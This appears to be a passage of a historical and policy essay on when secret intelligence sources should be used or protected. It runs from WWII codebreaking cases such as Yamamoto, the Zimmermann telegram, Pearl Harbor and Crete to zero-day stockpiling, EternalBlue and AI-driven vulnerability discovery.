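Long-range fighters flew from Guadalcanal, with a ship's compass in the leader's aircraft to help him navigate over the sea. They met Yamamoto's party near Bougainville, as planned, and shot down his aircraft. The plan left little room for error, because the fighters would have missed Yamamoto if he had changed his timetable.

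The cover story was that Australian coast watchers, who reported on Japanese movements from behind enemy lines, had supplied the information from near Rabaul. A watcher could have seen a bomber and six fighters take off, but American fighters that waited for such a report would hardly have had time to reach Bougainville before the Japanese planes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Vengeance* says the pilots, who had been told only that the target was an important person, soon worked out where the information had really come from.

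American silence after the attack probably protected the source better than the coast-watcher story did. The Americans recorded the fight as a routine air clash. Japan hid Yamamoto's death for a month, and the American public learned of it only when Japan announced it. If the Americans had claimed the victory first, they would have had to explain how they knew who was on board.

The pilots now shared a secret with people who had never signed a promise to keep it, and gossip about the mission spread on American bases in the Pacific. The full story reached the newspapers in September 1945, just after Japan surrendered, in reports such as the N.Z. Press Association's *Yamamoto's End*.

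There is no good evidence that the ambush made Japan abandon its codes. Japan changed its naval ciphers from time to time anyway, so a change soon afterwards would prove little, as with the *Chicago Tribune* story. The Americans could certainly still read some Japanese messages, since the War Department was still issuing rules for using Ultra in the Pacific more than a year later.

It is unclear whether Nimitz was right to approve the attack. It killed a famous commander and shocked Japan, but it risked revealing that the Americans were reading JN-25. Reading the code also helped them find Japanese ships, and the loss of those ships hurt Japan month after month. The decision looks good partly because the Japanese did not conclude that their code had been broken.

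### One attack or many

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly suspicion can grow with each attack. Suppose a German staff officer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the Allies are reading his cipher. He believes a carrier would find one secret meeting in ten by luck, but half of them if the Allies could read the messages. Each attack on a meeting is then five times as likely if the cipher is broken. He should put the chance that it is broken at about one in 200 after one attack, one in nine after three in a row, and three in four after five in a row.

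American carriers sank five tankers at or near meeting points between June and October 1943, but not in a row. Other meetings went ahead undisturbed, sometimes because the decrypts came too late. A German reviewing the tanker losses would also have found five more that the Allies sank far from any meeting, on their way to or from port.

Cover works by offering another explanation that fits the attacks as well as a broken cipher does. If the officer thinks that a new long-range radar would also find half the meetings, he learns nothing from another sinking about which explanation is right. He may become certain that the Allies have some secret without becoming more suspicious of his cipher. According to USCIB, this is roughly what happened, as the Germans decided that the Allies had new devices for locating U-boats from a great distance.

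A single attack can still endanger the secret if it is precise enough. If the Japanese had initially put the chance that their code was broken at one in a thousand, and luck would bring enemy fighters to the right place at the right minute only once in a thousand times, the ambush alone should have raised their estimate to about 50%. But air fights over the Solomons were common in 1943, so the Japanese could believe that American fighters had run into a group of aircraft and happened to kill an admiral.

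### Allied care and German confidence

It is hard to tell how much Allied care contributed to Ultra's survival, but a similar German secret offers a useful comparison. Germany's naval codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, was reading many of the Allied convoys' routing orders and many of the daily reports in which London and Washington estimated where the U-boats were.

The Germans could therefore watch the Allies react to German orders. On 18 February 1943, for example, the B-Dienst learned the position of convoy ON.166, and Dönitz ordered a long line of U-boats across its path. Bletchley read this order the next day, and the Allies turned the convoy south. The B-Dienst picked up the new course the same day, so Dönitz added four more boats. Bletchley also read that order, but too late. The U-boats sank fifteen ships over six days, by Rohwer's count.

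An analyst who compared the times of Dönitz's orders with those of the convoy's turns might have noticed that the turns kept coming after the orders. Knowles said the Germans did become suspicious of such route changes. Despite Allied cover, they had much of the evidence they needed. Ultra stayed secret in this case mostly because German experts trusted Enigma.

The Allies were slow too. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* reports that they suspected the Germans were reading their convoy cipher but could not prove it until May 1943. They replaced the cipher on 10 June. Yet the Germans had been less careful than the Allies to protect their source. They referred to it in messages to U-boats, which the Allies were reading, and Rohwer called one such reference "an unpardonable carelessness". Since the Germans still kept their secret for so long,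 Ultra might also have survived a good deal of carelessness.

The Allies' care clearly made a difference in how they sent Ultra itself. They used their strongest ciphers, including the British Typex machine, which the Germans failed to break. The Allies found proof in a German message that their own cipher had been broken, but the B-Dienst never got the chance to find similar proof about Enigma.

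## Publishing too much and telling too few people: five cases, 1917 to 1941

A government can also use a decrypt by making it public, for instance to win over an ally or to justify itself to its own parliament. Britain made a German telegram public in 1917 and kept its codebreaking secret. It made Soviet telegrams public in 1927, and within about a year it could read almost none of Moscow's diplomatic messages. In August 1941 Churchill gave a broadcast describing mass shootings that he knew about from decrypts, but he didn't quote the decrypts.

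The opposite mistake is to guard a source so closely that the people who need the information never get it. A committee of the US Congress criticised Washington for this after Pearl Harbor, and General Freyberg's son blamed it for the loss of Crete. Pearl Harbor is the best evidence that secrecy can lead to deaths. The evidence from Crete is doubtful, and Coventry, which people also cite, does not support the claim.

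### The telegram from Mexico City

In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war. Germany would provide money, and Mexico would win back Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in *Cryptologic Quarterly*, traces the message's route. Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cable at the start of the war, so Berlin asked the American ambassador to send the message to Washington in code 0075, which he could not read. The German embassy in Washington put it into an older code, 13040, and telegraphed it to Mexico City on 19 January.

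Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking office, was monitoring the American cable and decoded most of the version sent in code 0075. The telegram might bring the United States into the war, but the British could not simply hand it over. Doing so would have revealed to the Germans that Britain was reading their codes and to the Americans that it was reading their cable. The text still had a few gaps, which might have made people doubt it.

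Captain Reginald Hall, the head of naval intelligence, dealt with all three problems by obtaining the copy sent to Mexico. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, British intelligence bribed an employee of a telegraph company there. Room 40 already knew most of the older code, so it could now fill the gaps. The Mexican copy also had the date and heading that the embassy in Washington had given it, so if that version were published, the Germans would look for a leak in Washington or Mexico. The British were prepared to "sacrifice" the older code if they had to.

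The British still waited more than two weeks, hoping Germany's new submarine campaign would bring the United States into the war without the Zimmermann telegram. In late February they gave the telegram to the American ambassador in London.

The American government then added its own cover. It obtained the coded telegram from Western Union's office in Washington, and an American embassy official in London deciphered it with keys from Room 40. President Wilson could truthfully say that his own people had obtained and deciphered it. The Secretary of State refused to say more because doing so might endanger certain people's lives. *The Zimmermann Telegram and Room 40* (2017) recounts that some Americans still thought the telegram was Allied propaganda until Zimmermann admitted writing it. The United States declared war on 6 April.

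### How the Germans explained the leak

Two days earlier, German investigators had finished a report on how the Americans got the telegram. The report, which *Cryptologic Quarterly* printed in translation, shows how well Hall's cover worked. The investigators considered whether the Americans had code 0075, had code 13040, or had received the text from a traitor. They ruled out 0075 mainly because the published telegram was dated 19 January, while a copy taken on the way to Washington would have been dated 16 January.

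They also thought it unlikely that anyone had broken 13040. A codebreaker who works out a code from intercepted messages is usually missing some words, but the published text was complete, including even "Arizona", which the embassy had needed four code groups to spell. The British had filled the gaps by comparing the two versions, so the second copy misled the Germans in a way Hall may not have planned. The investigators added that if the Americans had the code, they would have published the serial number and the instruction "decipher yourself" to prove the telegram was genuine.

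The investigators decided that treason was more likely. The embassy in Washington had kept the deciphered telegram unsealed in a cabinet that twelve officials could open. It had kept its codes in another cabinet, with a worn combination lock that nobody had reset since 1902. The investigators mentioned a rumour that the Americans had used a key supplied by the British, which was close to the truth. But they had found enough careless officials at their own embassy to explain the leak.

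Britain therefore kept its source, and the German report is excellent evidence of that. How much Britain gained is less certain. The historian David Kahn thought no other feat of codebreaking had had "such enormous consequences", but *The Zimmermann Telegram* argues that submarine attacks would very probably have brought the United States into the war eventually, and that the telegram only hastened its entry. The CIA's article of the same title, a review of Thomas Boghardt's book on the affair, says that "generations of schoolchildren have been taught" about the telegram's effect on American entry.

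The Germans discovered the truth about Room 40 some years after the war. According to NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), an American lawyer gained access to a file of more than 10,000 Room 40 decrypts in London in 1925. He took several hundred out of the country and gave them to the German government during a lawsuit in 1927. Within weeks, the German army and foreign ministry began urgent work on better ciphers. The paper attributes Germany's greater use of one-time pads to this work, along with the Enigma's plugboard, an extra set of cables that swapped letters and made the machine much harder to break. If that is right, carelessness with old decrypts harmed Britain more than using the telegram in 1917 did.

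### The telegrams read out in Parliament

British codebreakers read Soviet diplomatic messages for most of the 1920s. In *Experiences 1920-1939*, Tiltman recalled breaking a cipher that Moscow used with its delegation in London in 1921. He found that the keys were taken from lines of English poetry, and traced them to a pocket edition of George Wither, an obscure seventeenth-century poet, in the British Museum. After that the codebreakers could read each message as soon as it arrived. Tiltman then spent eight years in India, where he read Moscow's messages to Kabul and Tashkent.

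On 12 May 1927 the police raided the London offices of the Soviet trade delegation and of Arcos, a Soviet trading company. The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* explains that they were looking for secret papers stolen from the War Office. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, had to admit to the House of Commons that the police had not found the document he had given as the reason for the raid. His government wanted to break off relations with Moscow, and some of its best evidence was in decrypts.

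Baldwin read several of them aloud on 24 May, according to Hansard (1927), the official record of Parliament. One was an order from Moscow to its representative in Peking about Mikhail Borodin, an agent in China whom the Soviet government had denied employing. In another, the Soviet chargé d'affaires in London asked Moscow for material for a campaign against British policy in China. In a third, he doubted that the British would raid his embassy but suggested not sending certain documents by post for a while.

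Hall had misled the Germans about his source, but Baldwin offered the Russians no cover story. He read long passages word for word and gave their dates, senders and recipients, so Moscow could look up each telegram in its files. While reading one, he remarked that "there is one word missing". This pointed to codebreaking, because codebreakers often cannot recover every word, whereas a stolen copy would probably have been complete. The former prime minister David Lloyd George asked him to print the telegrams in full, including the headings, and Baldwin promised to print in full the one he had shortened.

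Two days later the Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, came close to saying outright that Britain had broken the cipher. An MP pointed out that the chargé d'affaires had denied sending the telegram about China. According to Hansard, Chamberlain replied that he thought the man had denied only that he sent it "en clair" (uncoded).

The government had one chance to obscure how it got the telegrams. Chinese police had raided Soviet buildings in Peking that April and taken a large quantity of papers. When the British government published the telegrams, Joseph Kenworthy, an opposition MP, asked whether any of them came from that raid. Hansard's *Documents Command Paper 2874* records that Chamberlain replied "No, Sir". Kenworthy then asked how Britain had obtained messages between Moscow and Peking, and Chamberlain refused to answer. If he had also refused to answer the first question, the Russians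 could at least have suspected that the telegrams came from the Chinese.

### What Britain lost in 1927

The Soviet Union introduced one-time pads for its diplomatic messages in 1928, and Tiltman wrote that he and his colleagues could read hardly anything after that. Boksa cites the historian Christopher Andrew's finding that Britain read almost no high-grade Soviet diplomatic traffic for the next twenty years, although it had some success with the Communist International, the Moscow organisation that directed foreign communist parties. Alastair Denniston, the head of the codebreakers, wrote bitterly that the government had found it "necessary to compromise our work beyond question".

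Tiltman recalled that Soviet clerks could use each sheet of the new one-time pads twice, reading it in opposite directions. Reusing a key helps codebreakers, and Chris Intel Corner's *Compromise of Soviet codes in WWII* (2014) cites a declassified report that the Germans read messages encrypted with this first version in the 1930s. The British might have done so too with more people or more luck. But they had lost easy access to Soviet messages in return for public support for breaking off relations, which a later government restored in 1929.

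The dates make it very likely that the speeches caused the change of cipher, but there are other possible causes. Tiltman described a series of new Soviet ciphers between 1921 and 1928, so Moscow was already replacing them regularly. The raid also gave Moscow reason to worry, because the police had found the trade delegation's cipher clerk, Anton Miller, burning papers in his room and had struggled with him over a box of documents. Any government would replace its keys after that, but it would have less reason to replace the whole system unless it knew that the British were breaking the cipher and not just stealing keys.

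The codebreakers had warned against this. Britain had already published Soviet decrypts in 1920 and 1923, and Bletchley Park describes Denniston as "appalled" by what the government did in 1923 and 1927. By Tiltman's dates, the Soviet cipher changed in about November 1920 and again early in 1921, but he found a way in by April. Ministers who remembered this could easily have thought that the codebreakers would always find a way back, which may help to explain why they took the risk again.

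### The police messages and Churchill's broadcast

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, police units followed the army and began shooting Jews in large numbers. Their commanders reported the totals by radio in a hand cipher that Bletchley could read. *British Intelligence in the Second World War*, the official history by Hinsley and others, summarises these decrypts. On at least seven occasions between 18 July and 30 August, reports from the central part of the front described mass shootings. On 7 August the police commander there claimed 30,000 executions since his men had entered Russia. In the south, the police reported shooting Jews on seventeen occasions between 23 and 31 August, in groups of 61 to 4,200.

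Churchill spoke on the radio on 24 August, after returning from a meeting with President Roosevelt. He said that German "police-troops" were carrying out scores of thousands of executions in cold blood, and that "We are in the presence of a crime without a name." He did not say how he knew, and he called the victims Russian patriots, without mentioning Jews. Martin Gilbert, his biographer, thought that he left the Jews out to protect the codebreaking. He may have, but mentioning the police and giving such a large figure revealed at least as much as mentioning Jews would have. Most of the reports from the south, which were the most explicit about Jews, also arrived too late for the speech.

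On 13 September Kurt Daluege, the head of the German uniformed police, warned his commanders that the enemy might be deciphering their radio messages. Bletchley also read his order to send secret information, such as the numbers of executions, by courier.

Nobody seems to have found a German document that links the order to the broadcast twenty days earlier, although several writers have connected the two. Richard Breitman's *Official Secrets* (1998), the fullest study of what the British learned from the police messages, treats the speech as a risk to the source. But the speech was not strong evidence that Britain had broken a cipher, because Churchill could have learned of the shootings from the Soviet government, which had people behind the German lines. Daluege also had good reason to be careful without the speech, because his men were using a fairly simple cipher to report mass murder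 from places near the front.

The British lost some information because of the order, but they kept the source. The police changed their cipher that autumn, and Bletchley broke the new one. In 1942 it also read daily prisoner figures for several concentration camps, which the SS sent in an Enigma key. In any case, the British had already decided to pay less attention to the shootings. On 12 September, the day before Daluege's order, Bletchley noted that everyone should by now understand that the police were killing all the Jews they caught, and proposed to stop reporting "these butcheries" specially unless somebody asked.

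### What more publicity could have done

Breitman argued that the Allies could have used what they knew much more, and that radio warnings might have led some Jews to flee or hide. While Stalin was allied with Hitler, from 1939 to June 1941, Soviet newspapers had said little about how the Nazis treated Jews, and many people had no idea what to expect. Kiev did not fall until 19 September, and at the end of that month the Germans shot more than 33,000 Jews there in two days.

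But a broadcast from London would have reached very few of these people. The Soviet government had confiscated private radios when the war began, and the Germans punished people for listening to foreign stations. Britain could not have stopped the shootings by force either, since it had no troops within a thousand miles. A warning might have done more good in countries such as France, Holland and Hungary, where deportations to the death camps came later and more people could hear the BBC. Historians can only guess how many would have believed it.

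The Allied governments could also speak about the murders without endangering the decrypts. In December 1942 they publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews, largely on evidence that the Polish resistance had smuggled out. Before then they had less evidence from other sources to use as cover, but Churchill could have named the Jews as victims in August 1941 without giving figures, as he did in a message to the *Jewish Chronicle* that November.

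The police decrypts stayed secret long after the danger had passed. The Allies did not use them as evidence at Nuremberg, and historians could not read most of them until the 1990s. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, the commander who had claimed the 30,000 executions, testified for the prosecution at Nuremberg. German courts later convicted him of other killings, but nobody ever tried him for the murder of Jews. This is the clearest harm done by keeping the decrypts secret, though it came after the killing was over.

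### Pearl Harbor

Before the war with Japan, American codebreakers could read Tokyo's most secret diplomatic messages, and they called the results Magic. Only a dozen or so people in Washington regularly saw the decrypts, and the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, did not. On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the fleet at Pearl Harbor and killed more than 2,400 Americans.

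A joint committee of Congress investigated, and USCIB quotes its majority report at length. The committee agreed that Magic had to stay secret, but said officials had treated the fact that the codes were broken as more important than "the information obtained from decoded traffic". It called this reasoning "rather specious" and found that it had left many policy-making officials in Washington unaware of the most relevant information about Japan.

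It thought the Army and Navy could have protected the source by paraphrasing the messages, and should have given Magic to everyone who needed it to do his job properly. It pointed out that many technicians, translators and clerks already knew the secret because they produced the decrypts, and that senior officials deserved at least as much trust. It also wanted commanders to receive crucial intelligence with the best available estimate of what it meant.

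According to the USCIB review, the American government had already passed on information from these decrypts. The review says that in June 1941 Britain and the United States agreed to warn Moscow of the coming German invasion, which they had learned about by reading the Japanese diplomatic cipher. Its author was relying on memory and had found no record of this. If he was right, the two governments gave Moscow a warning from the same source that Washington kept from its own admiral in Hawaii six months later.

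On 24 September 1941, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships were in each. Army codebreakers translated the message in October. Japan asked about ships in other ports too, but in less detail. Kimmel regretted not seeing this decrypt more than any other, and later said it would have changed how he prepared.

Secrecy also delayed the last warning. On the morning of the attack, a decrypt showed that Japan's ambassador had orders to deliver a final note at 1 p.m. Washington time, 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. Shortly before noon, nearly an hour and a half before the first bombs fell, George Marshall decided to alert the Pacific commands. He had a scrambler telephone on his desk but did not trust it to keep the message secret. Army radio could not get through to Honolulu, so the warning went by commercial telegraph, and a messenger delivered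 it to Short's headquarters after the attack had ended. A telephone call might have given gunners time to man their guns and pilots time to take off.

Washington clearly kept this information from people who could have used it, but how many lives were lost as a result is much less certain. None of the diplomatic decrypts mentioned a planned attack on Pearl Harbor. Kimmel and Short had also received a general war warning on 27 November, and neither had put his forces on full alert against an air attack. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the main difficulty was picking out the few important signals from a mass of misleading ones. Sending more decrypts to Hawaii would not have solved that problem unless somebody there had time to study them. Admiral Nimitz, who took over the fleet, thought an earlier warning could have made things worse, because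 Kimmel might have taken his battleships out to meet a stronger enemy, and they would have sunk in deep water with most of their crews.

Even so, an hour's notice would probably have saved some of the men who died below decks or beside parked aircraft. The secrecy gained very little, because a caller who said only that war might start that day would have told an eavesdropper almost nothing about codes. The Army and Navy seem to have accepted the criticism before the committee made it, since they changed their rules soon after the attack. By May 1943 their rules were practically the same as the British ones.

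### Crete

German paratroopers invaded Crete on 20 May 1941. Codebreakers at Bletchley had read much of their plan, and Major-General Bernard Freyberg, the New Zealander in command of the island, had known for a week that they would try to seize its airfields. But he had left the ground just west of the airfield at Maleme undefended. The Germans landed there, captured the airfield and flew in reinforcements, which decided the battle. Britain lost the island within two weeks, and the Germans took about 12,000 prisoners, including many Australians and New Zealanders.

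Freyberg's son Paul offered an explanation in *Bernard Freyberg, VC* (1991), based largely on what his father had told him. He wrote that General Archibald Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, told Freyberg about Ultra but forbade him to act on it unless he had the same information from another source. Wavell refused to let Freyberg move troops to the gap at Maleme because the Germans might have noticed and guessed why. If this is true, Britain lost Crete partly to protect Ultra.

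Antony Beevor disagreed in *Crete: The Battle and the Resistance*, published the same year. He argued that Freyberg had misread the decrypts. The decrypts mentioned troops who would come by sea as well as by air, and Freyberg kept much of his force near the coast to meet a large landing that the Germans had never planned. On 21 May he received a decrypt that mentioned an attack on the town of Canea and then, separately, a landing from small ships. According to Beevor, Freyberg took these to be a single operation. He would not release a battalion from the coast for the counter-attack on Maleme until another had replaced it, so the counter-attack started hours late and failed.

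Freyberg wrote after the war that he had worried mostly about landings from the sea. His defenders can fairly reply that he was not allowed to mention Ultra, so he had to give another reason. But nobody has produced Wavell's order, and the strict rules that the Allies wrote down later in the war did not yet exist in that form. Mistakes unrelated to codebreaking also helped the Germans take Maleme. On the first night, the battalion commander there lost touch with his forward companies, thought the Germans had overrun them, and withdrew from the hill above the airfield.

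The son's account may still be partly right, since Wavell could well have told Freyberg to be careful, and a cautious man might have taken that as a prohibition. But such caution would probably have gained little. The Germans thought there were only about 5,000 troops on the island, when there were more than 40,000, so they might not have noticed one more battalion. Even if they had, they would have had little reason to suspect their ciphers. They had just conquered mainland Greece with much help from their air force, so any general on Crete would have expected an attack from the air and put men around his airfields.

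## Software flaws kept secret for attack

Intelligence agencies now get much of their information by breaking into computers, often through flaws in common software. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, and an exploit is a tool that uses a flaw to break in. Like a broken cipher, a zero-day is most useful while the other side believes its systems are secure.

An exploit is riskier to use than a decrypt because it has to reach the victim's computer. Bletchley intercepted German radio messages without leaving a trace in Germany, and risked discovery only when somebody acted on them. But even a spy who only wants to read a file may leave behind a copy of the exploit, or a recording of the network traffic that delivered it. The victim's experts can study this and report the flaw to the software's maker, whose repair, or patch, will also protect the spy's other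 targets. They can also keep quiet and use the exploit themselves.

The NSA may have revealed some of its tools by using them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of tools attributed to the NSA since March 2016, months before anyone leaked them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools from traffic it captured during an American attack.

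Software also differs from Enigma in that both sides use it. Britain lost nothing by leaving German ciphers weak, but a government that keeps quiet about a flaw in Windows leaves its own hospitals and banks open to attack by anyone else who finds it.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. It damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Axelrod and Iliev used it as a test case for their model.

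They judged that Stuxnet probably had low persistence, because it relied on four zero-days and a patch for any of them could have spoiled part of the operation. Its stealth was good, and nobody detected it for 17 months. It made some of the centrifuges that enrich uranium speed up in short bursts, rather than wrecking them, while the control panel showed nothing unusual. The stakes were high, since delaying Iran is worth much more before it can build a nuclear weapon than afterwards. Under the model, the best choice in such a case is to attack as soon as possible, and the attackers apparently did. The worm temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and delayed Iran by perhaps six months.

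Axelrod and Iliev chose the values after the event, which weakens their analysis. The attackers could not have known that they would have 17 months, or that the worm would escape from the plant by accident. The escaped worm set a precedent for sabotage by computer and alerted the owners of American power stations and pipelines to the same danger. Axelrod and Iliev thought the attackers might not have given these effects enough weight.

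Axelrod and Iliev's reading of everyday Chinese computer espionage has the same problem. China was using its tools when the stakes were only moderate, and they suggested that it might have expected low persistence or high stealth. Either would explain what China did, but someone who picks the values afterwards can explain almost any timing. The model can still count against a decision, since it led them to call China's rare-earth embargo a mistake. But a proper test would require estimating the values before an attack, and they left how to do that to later research.

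### How long zero-days last

Much better evidence on persistence appeared in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, analysed more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016 and their exploits. The data came from a private group that developed exploits.

The average flaw lasted 6.9 years from its private discovery to its public disclosure. According to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, a quarter of flaws lasted less than a year and a half, a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, and no characteristic of a flaw indicated how long it would last. Developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), so a holder could expect years of use from a few weeks' work.

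These lifetimes fit the model's assumption that persistence is the same from year to year. If it is, an average life of 6.9 years means a persistence of about 0.86. A quarter of the flaws should then become public within two years and a quarter should last more than 9.6 years, which is close to what RAND found. The figure also supports the guess about Stuxnet. If each of four flaws independently has a 0.86 chance of lasting a year, the chance that all four last the year is only about 55 per cent.

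It is harder to say how often two people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year, well below the 14 per cent that the average lifetime implies, so neither number is very precise. Axelrod and Iliev had cited a lower rate for flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, 3 to 5 per cent over three years. But in a Harvard study, also from 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent a year.

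The RAND sample came from one group, which had picked flaws it thought worth exploiting, so flaws held by others may have longer or shorter lives. RAND could compare the collection only with public records. If Russia and the United States were both secretly holding the same flaw, RAND would have counted it as undiscovered.

Axelrod and Iliev used a 2012 study as a guide to stealth. In it, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that had used flaws before anyone disclosed them. They found 18 such flaws, and the attacks had lasted 312 days on average. If the risk of discovery were constant, that would give a stealth of about 0.3 over a year. Stealth is probably higher for the most careful attackers, because the study could not include attacks on flaws that nobody had yet disclosed.

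### EternalBlue

None of these figures allows for theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue, its exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. How the group got them is still not publicly known.

The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May other attackers used it in WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June another worm, NotPetya, used EternalBlue to spread and destroyed data at companies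 around the world. The two governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* counts both worms among the most damaging cyber attacks of the past decade.

As far as anyone outside the NSA can tell, no victim identified and reported the flaw during those five years of use. Judged by stealth and persistence alone, EternalBlue was an excellent secret, and the NSA had little reason to save it for rare occasions. But a thief who copies a stockpile gets everything in it, however carefully each attack was carried out.

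The patch was also two months old when WannaCry struck, but many computer owners had not installed it. A flaw can therefore still work against careless targets long after it stops being secret.

The calculation used for Ultra would also leave out the greatest danger of EternalBlue, that others could use it against people the NSA was supposed to protect.

### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

The U.S. government has a written procedure for weighing whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), dated six months after WannaCry, replaced an earlier secret version. "Equities" here means competing interests. When an agency learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known, it submits the flaw to a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies, including the NSA, the CIA, Homeland Security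 and Commerce.

The board considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm they could do with it. It also considers how useful the flaw is for intelligence or police work, and how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known. The policy is to disclose the flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. If members cannot agree, they vote. The board can also choose a middle course, such as advising people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, and each year it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The procedure does not cover every flaw, because an agency may have bought one or received it from an ally under an agreement not to share it.

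Outsiders can't check the results, but the stockpile may be smaller than people think. In 2016, Jason Healey of Columbia University asked an audience of hackers how many flaws the NSA was holding, and most guessed hundreds. He estimated dozens, based on interviews, public documents and budgets (Fortune, 2016).

Whether to keep a flaw secret depends mainly on whether an enemy has it too. If he does, disclosing it protects one's own side and deprives him of its use. If he doesn't, disclosure lets him repair his computers while he keeps the flaws that only he knows about. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concluded from RAND's study that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. Disclosure can also expose past operations, since a victim who learns of the flaw can search old records for signs that someone used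 it.

The case for disclosure is stronger than the low yearly rates suggest. At a yearly persistence of 0.86, a flaw is slightly more likely than not to become public within five years. RAND could not see what rival governments held, and its rates do not include theft. A flaw in software that nearly everyone uses can also do far more harm than the intelligence it brings is worth. The case for keeping a flaw secret is much stronger when it is in equipment that only one hostile army uses.

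### Whether AI has shortened the lives of hoarded flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 40 organisations to find and repair flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Robert Joyce (2026), who once ran the NSA's hacking unit, wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that all the code people rely on had become "a liability with a clock on it".

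Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more searching would make it more likely that someone else would find each secret flaw. The flaw's persistence would therefore fall, and its holder should use it sooner and at lower stakes.

The best evidence that this is happening comes from the Linux operating system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting the same flaws. New documentation for the Linux kernel, the core of the system, tells people to treat any flaw they find with AI as public, because several researchers find such flaws at once, "often on the same day". Persistence is close to zero for these flaws. But popular tools find them easily, and a government's best exploits may use flaws that the tools miss.

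According to *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attackers and defenders seldom found the same flaws when people searched by hand, because each side covered only a little of the world's code. If defenders can use AI to search nearly all of it, they will find most of the flaws attackers have. The essay guesses that Mythos, together with earlier methods, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it examined. If a spy agency's flaws in that code were no harder to find than others, it would lose the same share of them once everyone had installed the patches.

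There are reasons to doubt that the losses have been that large so far.

- Another search can still find more. Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026), an opinion piece from the security firm Xint, says its team reproduced some of Mythos's findings and then found 12 more zero-days in the same code.
- Repairs are slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Anthropic counted more than 23,000 findings from Glasswing, but only 126 had led to entries in CVE, the public catalogue of flaws, by the time of a review covering the first half of 2026. Some companies repair flaws without an entry, so the true number of repairs is higher.
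- AI may find different kinds of flaw from those attackers use. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* compared the two groups and got a similarity score of only 0.22. But it used flaws with publicly known exploits, which may be a poor guide to what governments hoard.

Google's figures are also inconclusive. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google saw attackers use an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025. We would expect this rise if holders were hurrying to use their stockpiles before they expired, but also if AI had made new zero-days easier to find. In May, Google reported that hackers had found and used a zero-day with the help of an AI model.

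Nobody appears to have repeated RAND's study on flaws held since these tools arrived. It is plausible that AI has shortened the lives of hoarded flaws, but this is a deduction, and so is any estimate of how much. The table shows the threshold rule's recommendations under three sets of assumptions, with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 each year and a discount of 0.9. The top row uses the older measurements, and the other two use invented values.

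| Assumption | Persistence | Stealth | Use the flaw when the stakes reach | Value of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI searches | 0.86 | 0.3 | 16 | 20.3 |
| AI lowers persistence only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 14.9 |
| AI lowers both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 12.8 |

The holder should become less patient in both cases, but the change should be smaller if AI also lowers stealth. It probably does, since a defender who knows that a flaw exists can use AI to look for it. Schneier (2026) discussed a new GrayKey feature that stops locked iPhones from deleting old data, so that the tool can still extract it. He presumed that Apple's engineers could find and fix the flaw now that they knew it existed, and noted that AI is very good at this.

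A forum post by someone who claims no expertise in security, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, asks whether holders of secret flaws will now rush to use them. It gives several reasons why they might not. The most valuable targets may still be worth waiting for, as they are in the table's top row. Holders who expect AI to find them new flaws will also care less about losing the old ones. This second reason seems instead to favor using the flaws soon, because a holder who can easily replace a flaw has less to lose by risking it.

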